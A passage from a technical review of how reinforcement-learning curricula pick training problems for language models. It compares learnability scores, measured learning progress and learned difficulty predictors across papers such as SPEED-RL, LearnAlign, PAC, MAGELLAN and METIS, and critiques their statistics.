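Their own measurements complicate the remark. With GRPO's division, the correlation between a problem's learnability and the squared length of its gradient was 0.13 on grade-school problems (not significant) and 0.38 on competition problems (significant). Without the division, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.42. The division made little difference, perhaps because it does not fully cancel the effect of the success rate on the update, as the formula with S and F shows. The correlations were stronger for PPO, at 0.38 and 0.71.

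### Signal, noise and speed

A second theorem deals with the noise in the gradient. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, define a signal-to-noise ratio for a problem as the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate that the program computes from N attempts. For a reward function that is smooth enough, one update of a standard size satisfies

expected improvement ≥ ½ × (length of gradient)² × (1 − 1/ratio)

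so the guarantee disappears once the ratio falls below 1. Their theorem then ties the ratio to the success rate. For at least three attempts, and for p below 1/4 or above 3/4,

ratio < 4N × p(1−p)

With 24 attempts and a success rate of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 4 × 24 × 0.0099, or about 0.95, so even 24 attempts give an estimate with at least as much noise as signal.

The proof splits the noise into randomness in how many attempts succeed and randomness in which solutions the model writes. It drops the second part, so the true ratio can be much lower than the bound. The theorem also doesn't cover success rates between 1/4 and 3/4, so it supports avoiding very easy and very hard problems but gives no reason to prefer a success rate of 0.5 over one of 0.3.

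The argument does improve on LILO's in one way. It largely holds under GRPO's normalisation, because dividing all the advantages in a group by the same number scales the signal and the noise equally.

The practical method, SPEED, saves time by having the model first make only a few attempts at each candidate problem, typically four to eight. If they all succeed or all fail, the program drops the problem. Otherwise the model makes the remaining attempts, for a total of 24 in the experiments. To keep the hardware busy, the program runs these remaining attempts together with the first attempts at the next batch of problems.

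Filtering can remove many problems. Zhang and colleagues had two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, attempt 1,000 problems 50 times each. The smaller model never solved about 34 percent of them, and the larger never solved about 26 percent. Writing the solutions took about twice as long as updating the model in their runs, whereas training took most of the time in LILO's PPO runs, so early screening could save more time in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

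SPEED cut the hours needed to reach a set accuracy on mathematics tests by an average factor of 3.3, and by a factor of between 2 and 6 in most comparisons. The largest reduction was from 9.7 hours to 1.6 and the smallest was from 17.1 to 15.1, both with the 7-billion-parameter model. SPEED was also about three times faster than DAPO, which applies a similar filter only after the model has written every solution. We would expect this on the deflationary reading, since much of the gain comes from not generating attempts that the algorithm cannot use.

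In a notice dated 5 September 2025, Zhang and colleagues warn that they are investigating an unspecified issue in the preprint and that its results may change. The bound follows from standard binomial formulas that readers can check by hand, so the timings should be treated with more caution than the theorem.

They also show that training with the screening step amounts to maximising the average of Φ(p), where Φ always rises with p. This directly supports the deflationary reading, because the best possible model is the same as before, one that solves every problem every time. The filter only changes how much weight each problem gets during training, and it has a drawback on hard problems. When successes are very rare, one usually counts only if it occurs during screening, so with 4 screening attempts out of 24, about five sixths of them are lost.

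### Is p(1−p) the right formula?

These theorems concern the size or reliability of the gradient. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing a small training set before reinforcement learning begins, defends the formula itself more fully. It repeats the informal argument about useful successes and room for improvement, and adds three others.

First, Li and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025) and Bae and colleagues (2025) for the result that the variance of the reward, p(1−p), is a lower bound on the divergence between the initial model and the optimal one. Divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Li and colleagues take this bound as a sign that high-variance problems are informative.

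Suppose the optimal model writes the same correct solutions as the current one, in the same proportions, and no wrong ones. Its divergence from the current model is then −log p, where p is the current model's success rate. At p = 0.5, the divergence is 0.69 and the reward variance is 0.25. At p = 0.01, the divergence is 4.6 and the variance is 0.01. The bound holds in both cases, but the current model is much further from the optimum on the harder problem, despite the lower variance. Low variance therefore means that the model's current attempts provide little information about how to improve, even when there is much left to learn.

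Li and colleagues also claim that p(1−p) is the unique smooth, symmetric function that has a single peak at intermediate difficulty, is zero at p = 1, and agrees with measures based on Fisher information (a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity). The conditions on shape don't make it unique, since the square of p(1−p) and sin(πp) also meet them. Only the Fisher information condition can single out p(1−p), and whether it does depends on which quantity is treated as unknown. The Fisher information from one attempt is p(1−p) if the unknown is the log-odds of success, but it is 1/(p(1−p)), which is lowest at p = 0.5, if the unknown is p itself.

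The exact formula hardly matters for a method such as LILO, because any symmetric function that peaks at 0.5 ranks problems by how far their success rate is from 0.5 and so selects the same batch. The assumption of symmetry matters more, because it gives a problem the model solves 30 percent of the time the same score as one it solves 70 percent of the time.

Their remaining argument is a theorem for the case of one right answer and one wrong answer. In this case, the gradient equals p(1−p) times a direction vector, which is the simplest form of the formula with S and F. They conclude that, for a fixed problem and model, the gradient's length is proportional to p(1−p). But fixing the problem and model also fixes p, so nothing is left to vary. Comparing different problems requires their direction vectors to have similar lengths, which the theorem doesn't establish.

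### When every attempt fails

Mathematics datasets contain many problems of medium difficulty, but in harder domains most groups can be useless to GRPO. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a form of self-play for software repair in which one model damages a working program and a second model, the student, tries to repair it. Automatic tests check whether each repair succeeds.

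The student made four attempts at each task. In 47 of the 63 groups every attempt failed, in 3 every attempt succeeded, and only 13 had mixed results. GRPO could learn nothing from the 50 uniform groups, which were 79 percent of the total. The usable groups came from a few of the original programs, although the researchers had sampled evenly across four programming languages. With so few attempts, the 47 failed groups probably included some tasks the student could sometimes solve. A student that solves a task one time in five will fail all four attempts 41 percent of the time.

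The researchers then gave a stronger model, the teacher, four attempts at each of the 47 tasks. It solved 17 of them at least once and 9 at least twice. After brief training to imitate the teacher's successful repairs, the student succeeded on some but not all attempts at 3 of 5 tasks it had always failed, so GRPO could now use them. Five tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and the student may partly have been recalling repairs it had just studied. On 722 separate, real software problems, the student's successes rose from 195 to 204, which may reflect a small wider benefit.

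A learnability score of zero can thus mean either that the task is beyond the student or that the student lacks only an example of success. A filter based on the student's own attempts removes both kinds of task. The full method, which gave the student demonstrations for the second kind and repeated the selection as the student improved, raised its score on a standard software benchmark from 27.7 to 31.7 percent. Student-only self-play reached 29.1 percent, and adding a teacher without the same selection rules raised that to 29.9. The 1.8-point gap between this last method and the full one cannot be attributed to selection alone, because they also differ in other ways, including how they reward the model that creates the tasks.

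### Where gradient size falls short

Larger gradients are not all that matters when choosing problems. Li and colleagues selected problems by the raw products of their gradients, which is close to picking the largest gradients, and performance was worse than with a score based on the success rate. Their method favoured problems with short answers, because GRPO averages over the words of a solution and short solutions tend to have larger gradients.

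LearnAlign also takes account of transfer, the effect that practising one problem has on another. If the program takes a small step on problem i, the improvement on problem j is approximately the step size times the product of the two gradients. It is large when the two gradients point the same way and negative when they conflict. LearnAlign multiplies the learnability scores of the two problems by the similarity of their gradients' directions, averages the result over all problems j, and keeps the problems with the highest averages. Li and colleagues compared it with two rules that use only the success rate, choosing from 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on two tests, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

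| Training problems | 3B, MATH500 | 3B, AMC 2023 | 7B, MATH500 | 7B, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17,000 | 65.8 | 31.0 | 77.6 | 47.3 |
| 1,000 with highest p(1−p) | 65.0 | 33.4 | 74.4 | 46.4 |
| All with 2 to 6 successes out of 8 | 64.6 | 31.7 | 75.0 | 43.7 |
| 1,000 chosen by LearnAlign | 67.8 | 36.9 | 76.7 | 48.6 |

The ranking by p(1−p) and the crude filter gave similar results, as the arithmetic for GRPO suggests. Adding the directions of the gradients raised accuracy by 2.2 to 3.5 points over the ranking alone. The comparison has no repeated runs, but in a shorter version of the training, varying the problems used to prepare the smaller model for selection changed accuracy on these two tests by less than 2 points. Two problems with the same success rate can therefore differ in value because training on one helps more with other problems, which a score computed from a single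 problem's results cannot measure.

A model may not get better at a problem even when its attempts have mixed results. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO without the division to train a 4-billion-parameter model to operate simple web pages. On tasks where the model's success rate was between 0.2 and 0.8 before this training, the best of 18 configurations raised it from 37 to 43 percent. This was a gain of two successes in 35 episodes, and its margin of error included zero.

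The same procedure raised success from 20 to 42 percent on ten tasks where the model did better by sampling its actions than by always taking the most probable one. Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO can help only when sampling finds something better than the model's default behaviour. However, the experiment is an imperfect test of the learnability score, because the success rates between 0.2 and 0.8 came from the model's most probable actions on five variants of each task. A model could get a middling rate by always solving some variants and never solving others, and repeated attempts at any one variant would then show little variance.

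The order of problems is harder to explain. LILO moves from easy to hard problems partly because a problem's score falls as the model masters it, so harder problems rise to the top. But the theorems concern a single update, so they can't show whether one sequence of problems leaves the model better off at the end than another. GRPO's nearly flat curve between 0.3 and 0.5 is compatible with the small advantage that Li, Chen and Lu found for moving on to moderately hard problems, but it doesn't predict it.

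A plausible reason is that practice also changes which problems the model can learn from next, as imitating repairs did for some of the software tasks. Detecting this requires comparing the model's results at different times, but p(1−p) uses only its current results.

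## How does measured learning progress differ from learnability?

Learning progress compares a model's success rates on a problem at two times. Like MAGELLAN, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, define it as the gain from further training. A program that picks training problems can't observe that gain in advance, so it uses the latest stretch of training instead:

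progress = (p now) − (p earlier)

Both signals are therefore estimates of future improvement, but learnability is based on the model's present state and measured progress on its recent past. Some self-play systems also reward a problem-writing model for the solver's measured gains, but the methods below use progress only to choose among existing problems.

### When the two signals agree

Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, w, and its success rate is the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The slope of this curve is p(1−p), which is the learnability score, so if practice raises w by a small fixed amount, the gain in p is approximately proportional to that score. For example, raising w by 0.2 takes a success rate of 0.50 to 0.55 but a success rate of 0.10 only to 0.12.

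Policy-gradient training raises w in proportion to the slope, so the gain in p is proportional to the square of p(1−p). A problem at p = 0.5 then improves nearly eight times as fast as one at p = 0.1, instead of nearly three times as fast. The ranking stays the same, so a program that keeps the top-scoring problems would choose the same ones with either signal.

In this model, a single measurement predicts progress perfectly only because every problem responds to practice in the same way. In a real language model, which has billions of weights, two problems with the same success rate can respond very differently.

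### Where they disagree

Here are four problems over the same stretch of training, with invented numbers:

| Problem | p earlier | p now | Learnability now | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a coin that is flipped afresh at every attempt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guess a coin flipped once, whose result is stored as the answer | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| A solvable problem on which the model has stalled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
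| A hard problem on which the model is slowly improving | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Foster and colleagues raise the coin flipped afresh as an objection to their own method, LILO. LILO carries nothing over from one step to the next, so it can't detect that a problem's score has been high for a long time. Measured learning progress handles this case correctly, just as it let the curious robots ignore the noisy television. They also point out that learnability doesn't measure whether a question is worth learning, for instance because it resembles the test questions.

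Mathematics datasets rarely contain tasks as random as a coin flip, because their problems have fixed answers. The closest equivalents are probably questions where the model guesses among a few options, and programming tasks whose automatic tests pass or fail unpredictably.

Measured learning progress does no better than learnability on a coin flip whose result is stored as the answer, because memorising that answer raises the success rate. Detecting memorisation requires testing the model on similar problems it hasn't practised.

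Neither signal distinguishes the stalled problem from the fresh coin flip, although the stalled problem might become learnable after the model has practised something else. The slowly improving problem is the clearest case for measuring progress, because learnability ranks it last of the four, while progress ranks it above the two on which practice isn't helping.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a rough comparison of two reinforcement learning runs with similar estimated learnability but very different progress. In the first, the model began by solving about 30 percent of its attempts at grade-school problems, and its accuracy rose from 35.3 to 47.3 percent in 140 steps. In the second, a later checkpoint that already solved about 77 percent of its attempts at competition problems did not improve (55.7 percent before, 55.2 after). If every problem had its set's average success rate, the learnability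 scores would be 0.21 and 0.18. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to the many groups of attempts at competition problems in which all or nearly all attempts succeeded, so an average success rate may not show how many problems are useful. The two runs also used different checkpoints and datasets, so they don't isolate the cause.

### Why progress is hard to measure

An estimate of p from n attempts has a standard error, or typical size of error, of √(p(1−p)/n). The difference between two such independent estimates has a larger standard error, about √(2p(1−p)/n) if p has hardly changed. At p = 0.5 and n = 8, this is 0.25, five times a true gain of 0.05.

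For a gain of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, the standard error must fall to 0.025. That takes

n = 2 × 0.25 / 0.025² = 800

attempts at each of the two checkpoints. For a set of 17,000 problems, it comes to 13.6 million attempts per checkpoint, a hundred times as many as one pass through the set with 8 attempts per problem. The slowly improving problem needs fewer, about 220 per checkpoint, because results vary less when p is near 0.

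With only 8 attempts at each checkpoint, a program would mostly be responding to luck. The measured success rate on a coin-flip problem will appear to rise by 0.25 or more about 23 percent of the time. Noise affects absolute learning progress more, as it did in the monster game, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. Absolute learning progress on a coin flip averages about 0.20, even though there is nothing to learn.

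Noise can make measured progress track learnability. If the true success rate p has not changed, the average squared difference between two estimates, each based on n attempts, is 2p(1−p)/n, which is the learnability score times a constant. A program that ranks problems by the size of their apparent change, using few attempts, will therefore tend to choose problems of medium difficulty, including those decided by chance, such as guessing a coin flip.

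Small samples also make it hard to tell which problems a model can't learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines whether the sets of problems behind claims of unlearnability have been measured reliably.

### Ways to reduce the noise

The most direct remedy is to stop training at intervals and run the model on a fixed set of problems. This gives comparable measurements of every task, including those the program hasn't recently chosen, but the extra attempts use more compute. Keeping a running average of each task's training results takes less compute, but the average lags behind when the model improves quickly.

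Grouping problems helps most because all the attempts in a category count toward one estimate, but it hides differences within the category. If the model improves on half of a category and gets worse by the same amount on the other half, the average doesn't change. MAGELLAN instead trains the language model itself to estimate its chances of success on related goals.

A program can also measure learning progress by fitting a straight line to a category's recent success rates and taking its slope, which uses every step in the period instead of only the two ends. Pappalardo and colleagues list moving averages, fitted slopes, and choosing some tasks at random among the standard techniques.

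Even a perfect measurement of past progress can mislead, because it reflects an earlier version of the model and the gain may have come from practice on other tasks. As with the AIBO, it also can't help choose among tasks on which the learner has not yet begun to improve. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) points to another possible measure. Researchers usually track immediate performance, but they could instead let the learner adapt briefly to a task each time and track how its performance after adaptation changes.

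A program that solved all these problems could always choose the task that will improve most. Pappalardo and colleagues show that this is the best policy if all tasks matter equally, practice on one task doesn't immediately affect the others, and practice doesn't change how much the learner can gain later. The last two conditions rarely hold for a neural network that uses the same weights for every task.

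### What Self-Evolving Curriculum measures

In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (SEC), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of training category as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must learn by trial which of several slot machines pays best. Each category is a machine, and the payout is supposed to be how much the model learns from it. After each training step, the program updates a score Q for each category:

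new Q = α × (latest payout) + (1 − α) × (old Q)

It then chooses categories at random, giving higher probabilities to those with higher scores. Each category's score is a running average of the rewards for choosing that category, which Chen and colleagues define as the average absolute value of the advantage. They chose this measure because the advantage scales each attempt's contribution to the update.

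With GRPO's normalised advantages and a 0-or-1 reward, the average size over successes and failures is

p × (1−p)/√(p(1−p)) + (1−p) × p/√(p(1−p)) = 2√(p(1−p))

which is twice the square root of learnability. It peaks at p = 0.5 and ranks individual problems exactly as learnability does. Although the program averages the payouts over time, it never compares a later success rate with an earlier one, so the coin flipped afresh would earn the maximum payout indefinitely. An earlier method, Teacher–Student Curriculum Learning, also used a bandit but paid it for measured improvement.

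On their puzzle tasks, Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 to wrong answers in the correct format. If the model gets every attempt wrong but formats half of them correctly, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, and GRPO's division by their standard deviation turns the advantages into 1 and −1. A category the model never solves can then receive the same curriculum reward as one it solves half the time.

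SEC often worked well anyway. Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the three easier levels of several kinds of puzzle and tested them on a fourth, harder level. On Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the smaller model scored 54.2 percent with SEC and 47.9 percent with randomly chosen problems. SEC also raised its score by 6.0 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and by 6.8 points on puzzles that require finding the rule behind a sequence of digits. The larger model gained 3.4 points on the house puzzles but did slightly worse than with random choice on the other two. Like LILO, SEC moved from easier to harder categories as training went on, without measuring progress.

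### PAC, step by step

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, argue that a signal of this kind shows how strongly a category pushes on the model, and not whether the push raises the reward. Their method, developed at Alibaba, multiplies the advantage signal by a measure of recent progress. At each step the program does the following:

1. For every category, it averages the absolute advantage over the last 16 steps.
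2. It fits a straight line to the category's average reward over the same 16 steps and takes the slope.
3. It divides each slope by the sum of the absolute slopes of all categories, which gives a number between −1 and 1.
4. It computes the category's utility as (1 + normalised slope) × (average absolute advantage).
5. It updates a bell-shaped estimate of each category's value, which is wider for categories with less data.
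6. To fill each place in the next batch, it draws a random value from every category's estimate and picks the category with the highest draw. This is Thompson sampling, which keeps trying uncertain options.

The first 50 steps use all categories equally. Each batch contains 256 problems with 8 attempts each, so with three categories, each gets about 680 attempts per batch. For a category with a success rate near 0.5, a rise of about 0.03 over 16 steps would equal two standard errors if all the attempts were independent. If the eight attempts at each problem always had the same result, the rise would have to be about 0.09. Grouping problems into categories therefore makes it possible to measure a change that no program could detect on a single problem.

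The formula keeps the sign of the slope, so it lowers the priority of a category on which the model is getting worse, unlike absolute learning progress. The normalisation also discards the overall size of the progress. If every category has nearly stopped improving, it scales up the small remaining slopes, which are largely noise, until their absolute values add to 1.

Yu and colleagues tested PAC in two settings, with three random seeds for each. One used nine categories (three kinds of puzzle at three levels) and tested the models on a harder level. The other used mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. DUMP, one of the comparison methods, uses the same advantage signal as SEC with a different sampling rule. The table gives average test scores in percent:

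| Setting and model size | Random choice | SEC | DUMP | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine categories, 3 billion | 25.5 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 30.2 |
| Nine categories, 7 billion | 33.1 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Three subjects, 7 billion | 43.5 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| Three subjects, 32 billion | 55.6 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 60.0 |

PAC had the best average every time. The standard deviation between seeds was about 1 point, so its lead is fairly clear for the smaller models and weak for the largest. PAC reached the best competitor's final score in 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer steps.

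PAC's score depends heavily on the length of the period. With the 3-billion-parameter model and nine categories, the average score was 23.8 percent for a period of 4 steps, 30.2 for 16, 29.6 for 32, and 24.0 for 256. At 4 and at 256 steps, PAC did worse than random choice. Yu and colleagues attribute this to noise in short periods and outdated results in long ones. The slope and the advantage average use the same period, so the test doesn't show which is more sensitive to its length.

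### Does the progress term explain the gain?

Yu and colleagues say that the progress term moved practice away from the logic puzzles once the model had nearly mastered them, and that an advantage-only program would have kept choosing them. The values they report from a 7-billion-parameter run tell a different story. The utilities below are approximate, because they multiply averages over 50 steps:

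| Steps | Share of practice on logic | Advantage term, logic / maths | Progress term, logic / maths | Utility, logic / maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–100 | 58% | 0.61 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.42 |
| 151–200 | 59% | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.39 / 0.37 |
| 201–250 | 35% | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.36 |
| 351–400 | 25% | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.16 / 0.34 |

By steps 151 to 200, the advantage term alone put mathematics slightly ahead of logic, but the progress term kept logic in front a little longer. After that, the progress term changed the utilities by only a few percent, and the advantage term accounts for nearly all of the shift. An advantage-only run might have developed differently, but this run provides no evidence that the progress term corrected a mistake in the advantage signal.

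The ablations, in which Yu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, come closest to a direct comparison of the two signals on the same language model. They used the 7-billion-parameter model and the three subjects:

| What guides the choice | Mathematics | Programming | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 45.0 | 21.7 | 64.0 | 43.5 |
| Advantage only | 35.2 | 21.4 | 85.1 | 47.2 |
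| Advantage only (DUMP) | 38.0 | 20.8 | 87.3 | 48.7 |
| Progress only | 43.7 | 21.3 | 85.6 | 50.2 |
| Both | 44.6 | 21.8 | 88.8 | 51.7 |

Progress alone did 3.0 points better than advantage alone, and almost all of that gain came from mathematics. But random choice did slightly better than progress on mathematics, so the progress signal seems to have kept mathematics from being neglected without producing an especially good curriculum for it.

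The advantage-only row's results match those of SEC in the main experiment to the last reported digit on all five tests, although the two methods are supposed to use different sampling rules. The row probably reuses SEC's runs, in which case the ablation changes the sampling rule as well as the signal. Progress alone beat DUMP by only 1.5 points, about as much as DUMP's scores varied between seeds. These results favour progress, but not by enough to settle the question.

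### Measuring change without new attempts

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Curator*, avoid the cost of repeated measurement by reusing the attempts the model has just trained on. After an update, the program computes how much more or less probable each attempt has become, multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage, and averages the results. Suppose four of eight attempts succeeded, so the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. If the update made every success 10 percent more probable and every failure 10 percent less probable, the estimated gain is

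(4 × 1.1 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.9 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.05

This is the same gain that took 800 new attempts per checkpoint to detect directly.

The estimate takes little compute because it only checks whether the update favoured attempts that had already succeeded, which is what updates are designed to do. Measuring whether the new model succeeds more often would require an independent test. Guessing a freshly flipped coin would show a gain, because the update makes the lucky guesses more probable. For one small gradient step, the estimate is approximately the step size times the dot product of the problem's own sampled gradient and that of the whole batch. It therefore reflects help from the other problems in the batch, but it also counts some noise as improvement.

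A small language model learns from these estimates to pick problems, so the method doesn't need categories. Gu and colleagues compared it with SEC and with PCL, which favours problems with a predicted success rate near 50 percent. All the methods trained the same 3-billion-parameter model. The new method scored 62.1 percent on Countdown, against 58.9 for SEC and 57.2 for PCL, and its lead was widest on the digit-sequence puzzles (36.4 against 27.9 and 26.4). On a set of 500 competition problems, random choice beat all three. On the AIME, the new method's lead of 6.7 points over PCL and random choice amounts to two problems out of 30. These are the best test scores each method reached during the first 100 steps, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. Replacing the estimated gain with absolute advantage made the method worse.

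The cleanest comparison of measured progress with medium difficulty used a game-playing network trained from scratch rather than a language model. Pappalardo and colleagues trained this agent for about 1.5 billion steps in Craftax, a survival game with resources to gather and tools to make, and gave it 256 goals described in words. In five runs of each of two versions of the agent, choosing goals by absolute learning progress gave a higher average success rate than choosing goals of intermediate difficulty or choosing at random.

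The progress-based method failed when the researchers targeted a single difficult goal. Its final success rate was 0 percent both for collecting 64 pieces of wood and for placing a furnace. The agent never succeeded at first, so the target showed no progress, and the method had no basis for favoring easier goals that would have led toward it. When the researchers added a language model's advance judgments about which goals help with which others, success rose to 17 percent for the wood and 79 percent for the furnace.

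## Can a language model predict which problems it will solve?

Most of the methods so far find out how hard a problem is by having the model attempt it. This takes many attempts and gives no information about problems the model hasn't tried, which is a serious limitation with large datasets. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) trained models on OpenMathReasoning, a collection of more than 3 million mathematics problems. With ordinary GRPO, their 7-billion-parameter model practised 16 problems per step for 17,000 steps, so it saw at most 272,000 different problems, less than a tenth of the collection.

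A predictor reads the text of a problem and estimates the model's success rate, or the variance of its results, before the model makes any attempt. It learns from outcomes that ordinary training already produces, and it can apply what it learns from one problem to similar ones. Its accuracy is limited by how well the text indicates the problem's difficulty for the model. Three recent designs differ mainly in whether the predictor is a copy of the model, the model itself, or a smaller separate model.

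### MAGELLAN: a copy of the model predicts progress

MAGELLAN trains a language-model agent to reach goals written in words, and it estimates learning progress on each goal without stopping to test the agent. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with two trainable copies of one language model. The first copy acts, and the second predicts.
2. The predictor reads a goal and a description of the starting scene. A small added network converts its internal representation of that text into a probability of success, C.
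3. The agent attempts a goal, and the program stores the result. The predictor trains on the most recent results. Its penalty is −log C after a success and −log(1−C) after a failure, which is lowest on average when C equals the true success rate.
4. The program saves successive versions of the predictor. It runs the current version and an earlier one on the same goal, and the absolute difference between their predictions is its estimate of learning progress.
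5. It draws the next goal at random, with probabilities proportional to estimated progress. A share of the draws ignores the estimates, and this share falls from 100 to 20 percent during training.

Each prediction draws on results from many similar goals, so the difference between an earlier and a later prediction should be less noisy than one computed from a few attempts at a single goal. But a prediction can also change because the predictor has improved. If it first gives an impossible goal a 50 percent chance and later gives it 0, the measured progress is 0.5 although the agent has learned nothing.

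Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a small world described entirely in text. The agent can move to objects, pick them up and put them down. The easiest goals are to grasp an object, and harder ones are to grow a plant, a herbivore or a carnivore. Whether a goal is possible depends on the objects in the scene. For example, the agent can't grow a lion without water, because the lion's food chain starts with plants, which need water.

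Gaven and colleagues trained a 248-million-parameter model on a set of 25,000 goals, giving it 500,000 attempts, and repeated the training with 8 random seeds. Four fifths of the goals were impossible, and only about 25 required a carnivore. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a 90 percent success rate in every category. One comparison method chose goals at random. Another kept a separate record of results for each goal, but there were only 20 attempts per goal on average.

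A third competing method learned faster than MAGELLAN. Experts had sorted its goals into the four categories, plus a fifth group for all the impossible ones, and the program tracked progress for each group. Gaven and colleagues attribute its speed to better exploration. When MAGELLAN draws a goal at random instead of using its estimates, the chance of a carnivore goal is one in 1,000. The grouped program first draws one of its five groups, so its chance is one in five. The grouped program also had an advantage in this comparison because experts had already identified the impossible goals.

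The researchers also compared predicted and actual success on goals that the agents had never practised. The table gives the average gap over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record per goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
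| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

A method that keeps a separate record for each goal has no data on a new goal, so it predicts 0. It scored perfectly on carnivores because the agents never learned to grow one, which made 0 the correct prediction. MAGELLAN predicted almost as well as the method that used expert-defined groups, even though it wasn't given those groups, but both predicted the rarest category badly.

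MAGELLAN learned its own grouping of the goals. Before training, the predictor's internal representations of the goals showed no visible pattern, but afterwards similar goals lay close together and most of the impossible ones lay apart from the rest. When Gaven and colleagues kept the language model inside the predictor fixed, the results were poor.

Another test replaced all 25,000 goals with new ones partway through training. If the agent was already improving at growing carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new carnivore goals and kept pace with the method that used expert-defined goal groups. If the agent was making no progress on anything, the method with expert-defined groups found the next learnable goals sooner than MAGELLAN did.

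The experiment supports predicting progress over recording it separately for each goal. It doesn't show that progress is a better signal than learnability, because none of the programs used for comparison chose goals of medium difficulty. Little-Zoo is also deterministic, so it contains many impossible goals but none whose outcome depends on chance. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

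### METIS: asking the model in words

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, have the model in training make the prediction itself. Their method, METIS, asks it for the variance of its own rewards, which for a 0-or-1 reward is the learnability score p(1−p). At each step the program does the following:

1. It draws eight times as many candidate problems as it needs.
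2. For each candidate, it gives the model an explanation of reward variance and three problems from the previous step with their measured variances, chosen to be near 0, 0.10 and 0.25.
3. The model writes a short answer ending in one of eleven permitted values between 0 and 0.25.
4. The program keeps the candidates with the highest predictions, and the model makes 8 attempts at each.
5. The program trains the model on those attempts and also rewards each prediction by 1 − (4 × (predicted − measured))². An exact prediction earns 1, and a prediction of 0.25 for a problem with no variance earns 0.

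The predictions add only about 3.9 percent to the time each step takes, because one short answer replaces eight full attempts. The method also works when there is no simple success rate and problems are scored with partial credit, such as the share of tests a program passes.

The model's written reasoning can be poor even when its prediction is good. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the model predicted a variance of 0.12 for a problem whose measured variance was 0.109. Its reasoning was that the zero-variance example was simple, the high-variance example was complex, and the new problem lay in between. But variance doesn't rise steadily with complexity, since it also falls to 0 for problems that the model always fails.

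The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using three random seeds. METIS had the highest average score in most of these settings. The table shows the scores for two of them, in percent, averaged over four tests. The comparison includes SEC and PCL, the latter of which makes its predictions with a separate network.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | Programming, Llama 3.1 8B |
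|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.6 | 39.5 |
| SEC | 26.4 | 40.0 |
| PCL | 28.2 | 40.6 |
| METIS | 28.8 | 41.3 |

METIS leads PCL by 0.6 points in one case and 0.7 in the other, and the standard deviations between seeds are at least 0.5 points. On tasks where the model had to call software functions over several turns, METIS scored 49.8 percent and random choice scored 46.7 percent.

Zheng and colleagues also report speedups of up to 2.1 times, with a speedup of 1.1 times for the smaller Qwen model. They measured the time each run took to reach its own best checkpoint, chosen by its test scores. This time is noisy and differs from the time needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

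The predictions depend on the model following an unusual instruction, which is to rate problems instead of solving them. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave no usable prediction in 93.5 percent of its answers. When asked for the variance of a problem about seating four women on five chairs, it counted the seating arrangements and gave that number as its prediction. The program gave all candidates without a usable prediction the same fallback score, so its choice was effectively random, and METIS did no better than ordinary GRPO. The failure rate was 2.9 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, but it rose to 87.6 percent when the researchers removed the three examples, and the larger model also began solving the problems.

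The reward for predicting ordinarily has one hundredth the weight of the reward for solving problems. When Zheng and colleagues weighted the two equally, the predictions drifted toward 0.25 for nearly every problem and no longer distinguished good candidates from bad ones. The average mathematics score fell to 26.4 percent, below random choice.

### Goldilocks RL: a separate selector

Mahrooghi and colleagues use a second, smaller language model, called the Selector, with 0.6 billion parameters. For each question, it predicts the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1−p)), which ranges from 0 to 0.5. To fill each place in a batch, the program draws eight random questions and usually takes the one with the highest prediction, but one time in five it takes one of the eight at random.

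After the model makes 16 attempts at a question, the program calculates the actual standard deviation across them and adds it to a store of the latest 128 questions. The Selector regularly retrains on this store to minimise its squared error. For the largest model, the store covers only about the last nine steps, so the predictions can follow the model as it improves.

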